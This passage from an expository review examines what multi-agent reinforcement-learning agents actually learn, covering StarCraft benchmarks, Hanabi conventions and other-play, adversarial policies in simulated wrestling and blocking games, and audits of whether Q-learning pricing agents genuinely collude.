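- It randomises the starting positions. The two teams either mirror each other across the map, or the agents start in the middle with enemies on the diagonals around them.
- It gives each type of unit its own sight and attack range, with a minimum attack range, where SMAC had used the same ranges for all.

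Methods that had won nearly all of the old battles now won about half when the teams were the same size, and very few when they were outnumbered, especially at 20 against 23. The lower scores might only mean that the new battles are harder. Open-loop training failed to produce a good policy in any scenario, which is better evidence that agents now need their observations.

Ellis and colleagues added a version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure of seeing it later. Teams came close to solving some of the battles when teammates could also see that enemy, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when they never could. The agents had evidently not learned to pass on much of the missing information through their movements.

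### What the old battles can still measure

Researchers still use the original scenarios. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) supports a new training method with median win rates on nine of them. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses four, including 5 marines against 6, where open-loop training failed, and 8 against 9, where it did well. Others have added harder tests. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results on both SMAC and SMACv2. *MARPO* (2025) attributes overfitting to the limited variety of opponents in SMAC, and also tests its agents on a newer set of battles called SMAC-Hard.

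The old battles are still a reasonable test of which method finds a winning plan soonest. Ellis and colleagues accept that sequences such as focus fire may be difficult to discover. But a win rate on those battles is poor evidence that agents coordinate by responding to one another.

A recent audit gives a more favourable picture of the original SMAC maps than one might expect. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios from seven benchmarks. They counted memory as useful if it reliably raised the score and helped predict the agents' actions beyond what the current observation alone could predict. Memory was useful in 16 scenarios, including all 12 battles from SMAX, a faster re-creation of SMAC. Nine of these battles were original maps and three followed the SMACv2 design.

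The audit also checked whether adding one agent's history and current observation to a teammate's own improved predictions of the teammate's action. It did in six of the nine original maps and two of the three newer ones. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have increased the flow of information between agents as intended.

This is only a partial defence of the old maps. If the observations don't include the time, only an agent with memory can count steps and follow a timetable. The advantage of memory might therefore come from the timetable-following that Ellis and colleagues complained about. Giving the memoryless agents the time step and repeating the comparison would show how much of the advantage remains.

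The audit's overall conclusion is that success on these benchmarks "rarely requires" reasoning from history and private information. That seems too strong for a count of 16 out of 37 scenarios. In five of the other 21, the agents see everything, so there is no reason to expect memory to help. Excluding those five raises the share to 16 out of 32, or half.

Its positive findings need caution too. Tessera and colleagues report that one agent's past helped to predict another's next action in 30 scenarios, which counts as causal influence under their decision rule. They compared each measurement with the average of the same measure after shuffling each agent's actions. Without any real dependence, perhaps half of all measurements would exceed that average by chance. They also took the highest value across agents and training methods, which makes a chance success more likely. A shared enemy can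 also link agents' actions, as the shared prey did for the chasers in the pursuit games. Tessera and colleagues say later in the paper that their measures capture statistical dependence, not causation.

### A code that only one partner understands

In the card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. The team scores a point for every card it plays in the right order, from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25. A player can play a card, discard one, or spend a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The game ends early if the team makes three wrong plays.

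Hanabi agents trained in self-play score about 24, partly by giving hints a second meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair in which a hint about blue cards means "play your first card from the left". A partner who takes the hint literally would not know to play that card.

The simplest arbitrary convention of this kind needs only two levers. Two players each pull the left or the right one without consulting, and the team gets 1 point if they choose the same lever. A pair that trains together settles on one lever and scores 1 from then on. Which lever it settles on depends on the seed. Suppose three training runs ended with left, right and left. Pairing the first player from each run with the second player from each run gives this table of scores:

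| | Run A (left) | Run B (right) | Run C (left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A (left) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run B (right) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run C (left) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The self-play scores, on the diagonal, are perfect and do not show how poorly the runs do in cross-play. The other six cells are the cross-play scores, which average 2/6, or 0.33. With many runs split evenly between the levers, that average would approach 0.5.

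Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) made such tables for Hanabi in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They began with SAD, the best learning method for the game at the time, and tried two additions. One was a side task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable, and the other was their new method, other-play. For each combination they trained 12 agents, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and had every pairing play 10,000 games.

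| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, but the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. The best SAD agent used a hint about one colour to mean "discard your first card", while its worst partner treated the same hint as "play your second card".

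Other-play changes what training rewards. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected return of two policies together. Other-play maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, and E is the average over all such relabellings. In the two-lever game, φ swaps left and right for one player half the time. Whichever lever the players prefer, they then match half the time and expect 0.5, so other-play cannot help when the options are truly interchangeable.

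If we add a third lever worth 0.9 when both players choose it, no relabelling can exchange it with the others, because its reward is different. Choosing a 1-point lever still gives 0.5 on average, while the third lever gives 0.9 every time, so other-play selects it. Self-play would never do so, since 1 is more than 0.9. In Hu and colleagues' own example, nine levers are worth 1 and one is worth 0.9, so self-play agents from different runs would average only 1/9, or about 0.11, when paired.

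In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, but the ranks are not. During other-play, each agent therefore sees the colours in its own random order, which changes from game to game. A rule such as "blue means first card" stops working, because one player's blue may be the other's red. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained this way tend to hint the rank of a card that is safe to play. The method does not block every colour-based code, however. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works in any colour order.

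Interchangeable colours explain only part of the fall in cross-play scores, since card prediction alone raised those scores more than other-play alone did. The size of the fall also depends on how the partners differ. The 12 agents differed in network design as well as seed. Another self-play agent, which Hu and colleagues had picked for its cross-play score, scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether changing the seed is a hard enough test when implementation details can also vary.

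People differ even more from the partners an agent trains with. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with that self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. The two agents came from different training set-ups, so other-play may not account for the whole difference.

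### Is a private convention an artefact?

These codes are adaptive strategies rather than artefacts, even though another seed would have produced different ones. The receiver acts on the hints, and the team scores more because of it. A player who cannot see its own cards could hardly help its team to 24 points out of 25 without information from its partner. In the matrix games, by contrast, agents sent messages that were of no use to their partners.

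What the seed decides is which code a pair uses. A country's rule of driving on the left is just as arbitrary, and it still prevents collisions. The low cross-play scores do refute a broader claim, that the agents learned to work out what a hint means from an unfamiliar partner. "They learned a code with this partner" is true, and "they learned to play Hanabi with others" is false. A particular hint would be an artefact if it had no effect on the score, and one could find out by replacing it with another familiar hint in the middle of a game. (Economists re-match pricing programs for a similar reason, to see whether high prices depend on the partner from training.)

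Some conventions involve no signal. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, built a game in which four agents each choose an action on every step and earn a team reward for correctly predicting what the others will choose. Each agent sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step. Agents with memory scored 9.97 and agents without it scored 9.59. When agents received no observations, the scores were 8.94 and 9.23.

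The agents had fallen into regular patterns of action, which made them easy for their partners to predict without seeing them. When scripted partners replaced two of the four agents, scores for every kind of agent fell to between 4.0 and 4.8, and sighted agents did no better overall than blind ones. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the scripted partners began each episode at a random point in their cycles. But if the sighted agents had been using what they saw, they would probably have kept some advantage.

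Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside the scripted partners from the start. Agents with memory learned to identify the cycles, those without it did worse, and the blind ones failed. The networks could evidently learn to watch their partners, but doing so had not been worthwhile in the original game. Tessera and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the benchmark rather than the learner. However, a game that rewards agents for being predictable is an extreme case, and this one was built to make that point.

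In their 2025 paper, Tessera and colleagues also examined established benchmarks. In some versions of a task where separate agents control the parts of one robot's body, blind agents still made some progress. In Hanabi, agents relied heavily on their observations, but memory brought almost no gain. That result may reflect the two training methods more than the game, since Tessera and colleagues report in their 2026 audit that both methods failed to make good use of memory in Hanabi. The agents could also see the entire discard pile, which reduces the need to remember.

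Researchers now give similar tests to language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a miniature version of Hanabi with its payoff table made symmetrical, so that partners must choose between equivalent conventions, as they do with the two levers.

### Wrestlers, blockers and goalkeepers

A competitor has no wish to be understood, so one might expect competition to produce sturdier skills than cooperation. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies, some human-shaped and some with four legs, in four contests:

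- a race in which two agents start face to face and run to opposite ends
- "You Shall Not Pass", in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a line
- sumo wrestling in a round arena
- a football penalty, with a kicker and a goalkeeper

Agents generally gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat. They also received small rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, but these rewards shrank to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. Opponents were usually older versions of the agents in training, because learning against only the latest version let one side get too far ahead.

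The descriptions come from videos. Blockers raised a hand, and runners learned to duck under it. Human-shaped wrestlers took a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another run, one wrestler charged and the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball, which Bansal and colleagues describe as fooling the goalkeeper.

Some of this behaviour was directly rewarded. Goalkeepers got 500 points for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing after a save, because these bonuses made the defending look more realistic. Wrestlers were rewarded for standing early in training. To test the effect of the early rewards, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept receiving them throughout. In sumo, those agents only stood and moved to the centre, and they lost to agents whose early rewards had faded, so the fighting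 came from the competition.

The researchers also tested a wrestler's balance without an opponent. In the gentlest of five simulated winds, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for an agent trained to walk. In the strongest, the figures were 123 and 95. The skill carried over to a new situation, unlike shelter-building in hide-and-seek. The claim that a kicker was "fooling" the goalkeeper has weaker support. It would need evidence that the goalkeeper goes the wrong way more often after a feint than after a straight approach.

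Bansal and colleagues noticed that agents trained for a long time could specialise too much in beating the opponent they trained with, and do badly against opponents trained from other random seeds. They recommended training several policies together. They still considered the agents highly skilled, and later researchers treated them as the state of the art.

### Beaten by an opponent on the floor

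Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, froze these published agents and trained new opponents solely to beat them. The new opponents could observe how a victim acted but had no access to its network. They trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victims' training.

In You Shall Not Pass, the new blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for the ordinary one. It fell to the ground and lay there in a contorted position, never standing up. The runner could have gone past but fell over without being touched. The trained goalkeeper in the penalty contest also won without ever standing.

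Part of the contrast with the ordinary blocker comes from the rules. Bansal and colleagues gave a successful blocker 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and nothing if it had fallen, so lying down would have been a poor plan. Gleave and colleagues counted any failure by the runner as a win for the blocker. But the runner's task was the same in both versions, and a competent runner should not collapse in front of an opponent lying on the floor.

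The new blocker won because training had found movements that this runner could not cope with, not because any strange behaviour would have confused it. Gleave and colleagues also tried opponents that moved at random and opponents that did nothing, and these won less than 1 per cent of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. They won 30 to 50 per cent in the penalty contest, where a kicker can fail unaided.

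To learn how the movements worked, the researchers fixed the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a value typical of the start of a game, so the runner could no longer see what the opponent did.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Trained to beat this runner | 86% | About 1% |

The bottom row shows that the new blocker won by affecting what the runner saw. If it had won by getting in the way, the runner would have done worse when the blocker was hidden. The top row shows that the runner lost far more often to the ordinary blocker when it could not see that blocker, so it did respond to its opponent, and responding helped. This adaptive strategy works against the opponents the runner was trained for, and the new blocker exploited it. The fixed reading used to hide the blocker was also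 a familiar input, which avoids most of the problem with blanking a channel.

The blocker's behaviour almost doubled the win rate because of how the runner reacted to it. On video, however, it looks like the flailing of an untrained network, and an observer would probably dismiss it as an artefact. This is the reverse of the usual difficulty, which is reading too much into behaviour.

The strength of the effect varied. The 86 per cent comes from the only runner available for that contest and from the best of five training attempts. In sumo an agent loses if it falls, so instead of falling, the new opponents knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle them in 88 per cent of games. Against the other two victims, kneeling won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than the ordinary opponents won.

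Four-legged wrestlers were much harder for an attacker to beat. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because they observe only 15 numbers about the opponent's joints, while two-legged wrestlers observe 24, so an attacker has less to manipulate. But four-legged wrestlers are also steadier, which could explain the difference too. Giving two-legged wrestlers a coarser view of their opponents would distinguish between these explanations.

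The researchers also examined activity in the victims' neural networks. Games against the new opponents produced patterns that were very unlikely in ordinary games. Random opponents produced patterns almost as unlikely, but the victims beat them easily in most contests, so unfamiliar activity cannot be the only reason for the losses.

After the runner practised against the new blocker, that blocker's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. A runner that practised only against the new blocker forgot how to handle the ordinary one, but mixing the two opponents largely prevented this. Gleave and colleagues then trained fresh blockers against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as before. They used a different tactic, lying where the runner would trip over them. This tactic physically obstructs the runner, which suggests that the extra practice had removed the earlier weakness.

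More recent work builds this kind of disruption into training. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly divide a team into two groups. The method hides the parts of one group's observations that depend most on what the other group does, and alters actions to make the groups harder to coordinate. Teams trained under these attacks coped better than teams trained with earlier methods, even when some members were missing. An agent that manages without its teammates may have become more adaptable or may rely on them less, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

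Researchers have also moved such contests onto real robots. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) describes four-legged robots playing football after several rounds of training against each other. An attacker learned to bounce the ball into the goal off a wall, and the defender moved early to intercept the rebound. In a contest of two attackers against one defender, one attacker "waits patiently to attract the defender's attention". The rebound is visible in a recording, but the patience is a guess about the attacker's purpose, like the kicker's feint. An obvious test is to keep the defender at a distance and see whether the attacker still waits.

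## Price-setting algorithms: learned collusion or a by-product of training?

Competition authorities have taken an interest in whether pricing programs learn to collude. When two such programs settle on high prices, each may have learned that the other will retaliate against a price cut, or may never have found out that a price cut would raise its profits. Researchers have probably tested this question more thoroughly than any other about what learning agents have learned.

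Most of the argument concerns an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two simulated firms used Q-learning to set their prices. The firms could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate, but they ended up charging well above the competitive price.

### Two firms and a table

Each firm sells one product, which costs 1 to make. In every period both firms choose a price at the same moment, and the first firm's sales are

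q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 1 stands for customers who buy neither product. A firm's profit is its sales multiplied by p − 1.

The competitive price is 1.473. If both firms charge it, each earns a profit of 0.223, and neither can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, 1.925, maximises their joint profit and gives each firm 0.338. If both charge the same price between these two, each can earn more in that period by undercutting the other. For example, each earns 0.322 if both charge 1.775. If one cuts its price to 1.62, it earns 0.353 in that period and the other earns 0.237.

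The agents know none of this in advance. Each chooses from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembers only the two prices from the previous period. It can therefore face 15 × 15 = 225 situations, with 15 possible prices in each, so its table has 3,375 entries. An entry Q(s, p) estimates the discounted profit that the agent will earn if it charges p in situation s and then follows its best estimates. After each period the agent updates only the entry it has just used:

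new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)].

Here π is the profit it has just earned, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, p′) is the highest entry for that situation. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and δ is the discount factor. The main experiment used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Suppose the old entry is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the highest entry for the new situation is 5.2. The new estimate is then 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, so the entry rises to 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 5.24 = 5.036.

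At first the agents choose prices at random. The probability of a random choice in period t is e^(−0.000004t), which falls to 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, ending each once neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

By then the agents' average profit was 85 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Other researchers apply the same idea to prices and call the result the collusion index:

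CI = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

For an average price of 1.775, the index is (1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.302 / 0.452 = 0.668. This figure and the higher one of 85 per cent describe similar behaviour, because profit changes little as prices approach the monopoly level. Two firms that both charge 1.775 are 67 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level in price, and about 87 per cent of the way in profit. The index measures only how high prices are, despite its name.

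### A price cut that does not pay

Economists generally reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues looked for such a scheme with an impulse-response test. They froze the trained agents and forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the price that would earn it the most in that period. Then they let both agents follow their tables again.

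In the next period the rival cut its price too. Both prices then returned to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. The size of the forced cut made little difference to the rival's response, which in sessions that had settled at 1.78 was to drop to about 1.54. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the agent that had made the cut lost more during the price war than it had gained.

This looks like retaliation followed by forgiveness, but it could also be a mechanical return to a stable state, like a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl after a push. Calvano and colleagues argued against the mechanical explanation because, after small forced price cuts, both agents cut their prices much further before recovering. They thought a system drifting back to rest would not do this. Their argument is weaker for a Q-table than for a ball, whose position changes smoothly, because neighbouring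 entries in the table need not resemble each other. A small change in one price can therefore lead the agents to almost any other prices.

Retraining the agents under different conditions produced better evidence. An agent can learn to avoid punishment for cutting its price only if its rival can remember the cut and the agent itself gives weight to future profit. Without memory, the agents charged close to the competitive price. With memory but a lower discount factor, their profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent at δ = 0.35.

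The result for memory is hard to interpret because removing memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15. The agents can then explore each entry far more thoroughly, which alone might lead them to the competitive price. Lowering δ leaves the table the same size, but it alters the learning process, as Calvano and colleagues acknowledge, because estimates of future profit then make up less of each update. Still, if the agents had priced high only because they had explored too little, they should have continued to do so at a lower δ. Their prices fell instead, which is probably the strongest evidence for the punishment account.

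### Other ways to reach a high price

A later paper, *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes two kinds of high price. Collusion is genuine if the threat of retaliation makes a price cut unprofitable, and spurious if a cut would be profitable but the agents have failed to discover this.

They produced both kinds in a market where the firms sell identical products at a cost of 1 and the monopoly price is 2. Some agents explored at random. Others started with unrealistically high estimates for every price, so each price they tried fell short of its estimate and they moved on to another. Without memory, the random explorers almost always settled at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. The agents with high initial estimates settled on much higher prices, although they could not punish one another. When the researchers added memory, these agents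 still priced high even if they gave almost no weight to the future. The impulse-response test found no punishment in either case.

By this standard, the agents in the 2020 experiment colluded genuinely. Critics have proposed several other reasons for their high prices.

Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute the high prices to incomplete exploration. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) have since proved that incomplete exploration can produce them. Their agents start with a table of zeros and may, by chance, charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase. They then never learn that undercutting is more profitable, and keep charging the high price permanently. Agents can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way, so chance during exploration can determine which of the two prices they settle on. The proof gives only a lower bound on the probability,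 based on one unlikely sequence of choices, so it does not establish how often this happened in Calvano's sessions. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that would lead agents to punish price cuts.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) attribute prices above the competitive level to the updating rule. A Q-learning agent learns only about the price it has just charged. If it also estimates what every other price would have earned, and maximises only current profit, prices fall to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues reply that such an agent needs information about the market, and that Asker and colleagues designed theirs to expect competitive behaviour from rivals. They add that genuine collusion still emerged among these better-informed agents where it was feasible.

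Banchio and Mantegazza (2023) found that errors in two agents' estimates can become linked. Suppose that two agents without memory choose between a high and a low price. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, explain the cycle that follows:

1. While both agents charge the high price, they earn well and their estimates for it rise.
2. One of them tries the low price and earns more. Soon both are charging it.
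3. Profits fall, and so do the estimates for the low price. The estimates for the high price stay where they were, because neither agent is using it.
4. Both agents have had much the same experience, so their estimates for the low price fall below those for the high price at about the same time. Both switch back.

Conjeaud and colleagues tested this account by switching the agents from simultaneous to separate updates after 100,000 periods. In the run they describe, an agent that returned to the high price then faced a rival still charging the low one, and both ended up charging the low price most of the time. This is good evidence for the mechanism in agents without memory. It is less clear how much of it applies to Calvano's agents, which had memory and became competitive when they lost it.

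Two other results show that agents can keep prices high without seeing a rival's price. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied simple learners that were given no information that they had a rival. Pairs that followed a deterministic rule always ended up with high prices. Pairs whose random exploration faded, as in Calvano's experiment, sometimes did, and pairs that kept exploring at random never did in the long run. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) used a market much like Calvano's but let each agent remember only its own last price. Such an agent cannot respond directly to a rival's price cut, yet prices stayed high, even with unfamiliar partners.

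Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, questioned the impulse-response test. They found that price increases also set off price wars. Agents sometimes settled on an outcome worse than the competitive one and punished departures from it. Calvano and colleagues accept the finding about increases and call it puzzling, but still classify the behaviour as genuine collusion. They point out that a grim-trigger strategy, which cooperates until anyone departs from the agreed price and then competes forever, also punishes increases.

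The price path after a forced cut cannot establish whether the algorithms learned to collude, because strategies without any reward-punishment scheme can produce the same path, as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) showed in *Artificial Collusion*. A conclusive test would have to cover every way of departing from the usual prices. Den Boer and colleagues did this for agents choosing between two prices, but with 15 prices there are far too many pairs of strategies to list.

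### The audit of 1,024 pairs

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran most of the disputed tests on one set of agents. They trained 1,024 pairs in Calvano's market for two million periods each and then froze them. The average collusion index was 0.668. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 98.2 per cent of pairs both prices returned to their earlier pattern. The original finding therefore did not depend on one research group's code.

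The researchers then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, as it had after a forced cut, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average. This confirms Epivent and Lambin's result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede that a punishment rule may respond to any price deviation, so the test does not rule out such a rule, but it does show that the response is not specific to undercutting.

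### An opponent that really punishes

In the next test, each agent played against a scripted opponent that used a grim-trigger strategy, starting from a cooperative price. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77 per cent) undercut the opponent, which then charged the competitive price for ever. Across nine scripted opponents, the average collusion index was only 0.155.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso infer that the agents have no working model of an opponent. But a frozen agent with one period of memory chooses its first price from the previous pair of prices alone, so it could not have known what this opponent would do and would have chosen the same price against one that never punished. The starting prices may also have been unfamiliar to agents that had settled on other prices. The result is good evidence that most agents had not learned a general habit of maintaining a cooperative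 price, but poor evidence about how they treated their training partners.

Another test compared each agent's prices with the best single-period replies to its rival. The correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. This is also weak evidence against punishment, since punishing a rival means departing from the best single-period reply.

### Why the prices come back

Once both policies are frozen, each of the 225 situations leads to exactly one next situation. The agents must therefore eventually repeat a situation, and from then on they go round the same cycle or stay at the same prices forever. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this final pattern an attractor. They traced the path from every situation and found that in 914 pairs, or 89.3 per cent, all 225 paths ended at the same attractor, so prices in those pairs would return to it after any disturbance.

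For a null model, they filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of situations leading to the main attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Exact return to earlier prices after a forced change | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods before the return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Prices therefore returned in most cases even when the agents had learned nothing. Training made prices return faster and more reliably, and usually to a higher level.

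Calvano and colleagues found much the same thing in 2020. In 92 per cent of their sessions, prices returned to their previous level from every possible situation. They took this as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after any disruption. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret it as a sign that the agents were not responding to cheating in particular.

The single attractor is compatible with either view. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning agents in a simplified market learned win-stay lose-shift, a well-known strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In its usual form, a player cooperates if both players made the same choice last time and defects if they made different ones. When two such players meet, all four situations lead back to mutual cooperation within two rounds, which makes it the single attractor. The strategy also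 punishes defection. With the payoffs used earlier for this game, a player that defects once gets 4 and then 1, instead of 3 and 3. Defecting loses if 4 + δ is less than 3 + 3δ, which is true whenever δ is above 0.5. With a single attractor, high prices would return with or without a punishment scheme, so their return does not show whether there is one.

The pattern also includes a price drop before the return. The rival first responded with a price of around 1.5, and arbitrary table entries would not produce such a large drop, because the 15 available prices average about 1.70. The agents may have learned about most unusual situations while their rivals were still choosing at random. Against a rival in the middle of the price range, the best single-period price is about 1.57. A fairly low price could therefore have become the default in any unfamiliar situation, and it would look like punishment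 to an observer. Comparing the tables before and after exploration faded would help to check this.

The tables were large enough to hold a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand in tables of the same size, and both worked as intended. One charges the competitive price as long as the rival undercuts. The other keeps punishing forever, using its own last price as a record that it is punishing. When plotted, the hand-written tables form neat bands, while the learned ones look like scattered dots. An untidy table could still deter a rival, though.

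### New partners

The audit also included cross-play, with learning switched off. Over 2,000 pairings, the average collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The fall was just as large for agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price, so a mismatch in price levels did not cause it.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had paired their agents with new partners and let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered quite quickly, though not completely. They had already concluded that coordination was almost entirely specific to each pair of agents.

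The two results refute the claim that each agent learned a collusive strategy it could use against any rival, but neither settles the narrower question of whether the original pairs punished price cuts. Two pricing agents could share a punishment scheme that works only between them, just as two Hanabi players can share a useful code that nobody else understands.

### The best response to a frozen partner

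A punishment scheme has to make every kind of deviation unprofitable. In the audit, the one-period price cut from Calvano's test lost money in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92 per cent). On average, it raised immediate profit by 0.035 and reduced later profit by 0.208. But a deviating agent would not have to return to its old policy after one period. It could, for instance, find the price cut that its partner stops punishing soonest and use it repeatedly.

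With the partner frozen, a computer can find the most profitable policy exactly:

1. For each situation and each price, look up the partner's price in its table. This gives the profit and the next situation.
2. Start with any guess at the value V(s) of each situation.
3. Replace each V(s) with the highest value of π + δV(s′) that any of the 15 prices offers.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

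Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the learned policy of each of the 2,048 agents with the best response to its partner. The best response earned 17.5 per cent more on average, and 93.7 per cent more in one case. Only 124 agents had learned a best response, and both agents had done so in just one pair.

These figures seem to contradict the 2020 paper, which reports that about half of the sessions reached an equilibrium and that imperfect play cost the agents only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation allowed an agent to improve one decision while keeping its other choices fixed, and covered only the situations that arise in normal play. The method in the 2020 paper fits this interpretation, because it solved a set of linear equations, which would not be linear if the agent could also improve its later choices.

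An average gain of 17.5 per cent is quite possible even if no single correction matters much. The 2020 paper reports an average loss of 1.8 per cent per decision over all 225 situations. With δ at 0.95, a gain repeated in every period is worth 20 times a single one, so corrections of that size could be worth as much as 36 per cent.

This result is the strongest evidence against the punishment account. The partner's response made one simple price cut unprofitable, but it did not make high prices the best policy. Even if a real competitor could not see its rival's whole table, it might still learn to exploit that rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, an agent that kept learning while its competitors' strategies stayed fixed found a way to exploit them that was more complex than a single price cut.

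### How far the audit goes

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices last because the agents never try the deviations that would be profitable. As exploration fades, each pair visits fewer situations, and the estimates for the rest become outdated. To support this, they increased the number of available prices, which spreads the same exploration over more situations. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

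That experiment does little to distinguish between accounts of how the agents learn, because almost all of them would predict worse coordination with 200 prices. Each table then has eight million entries, and an agent that trains for two million periods never updates at least three-quarters of them. Calvano and colleagues, who trained their agents until they were stable, still found a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices.

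Length of training also affects the main result. The audit stopped every run after two million periods and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods. In five more pairs trained under Calvano's original stopping rule, without the restarts, the average gain from the best response was 10.4 per cent, down from 17.5. The simple cut failed in all five. A gain of 10.4 per cent is still large, but five pairs are too few to establish how much would remain in general.

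The audit covers only agents that use a table, with one demand formula and one discount factor. It does not explain why Calvano's agents priced more competitively when they cared less about the future. An obvious next step would be to repeat the best-response test at several discount factors. If fear of retaliation keeps prices high, the gain from switching to the best policy should be smallest where prices are highest.

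### Punishment under other algorithms and market rules

Other 2026 studies give more support to the punishment account. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the tables with neural networks that choose from a continuous range of prices. The learning method, soft actor-critic, adjusts how much it explores, and when it learns about one price it also updates its estimates for nearby prices. After 50,000 periods, 36 per cent of the one-period price cuts that Frick tested were unprofitable. In those cases the rival cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier levels. Of these unprofitable cuts, 83 per cent were also unprofitable when repeated for five periods.

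In a run that Frick presents as typical, small deviations led back to a high price, and larger ones led to a price near the competitive level. Unlike in most of the audited pairs, the outcome in this run depended on what the deviating agent did.

Several features of the study weaken it as evidence of collusion. Frick looked for retaliation mainly in cases where the cut had already turned out not to pay, which makes retaliation likely by selection. A cut can also fail for another reason. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41 per cent of cuts were unprofitable, more than at the end. The average profit gain was about 30 per cent, less than the 40 per cent that Frick gives as a benchmark for uniform pricing. And Frick did not calculate the best response to each partner. (Where cuts did pay, they usually gained only hundredths of a per cent.)

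Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, the method used to train the hide-and-seek agents. Pricing agents trained this way reached profit gains above 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods, but only by charging high prices whatever the rival did. A higher price evidently does not show whether agents have learned to punish.

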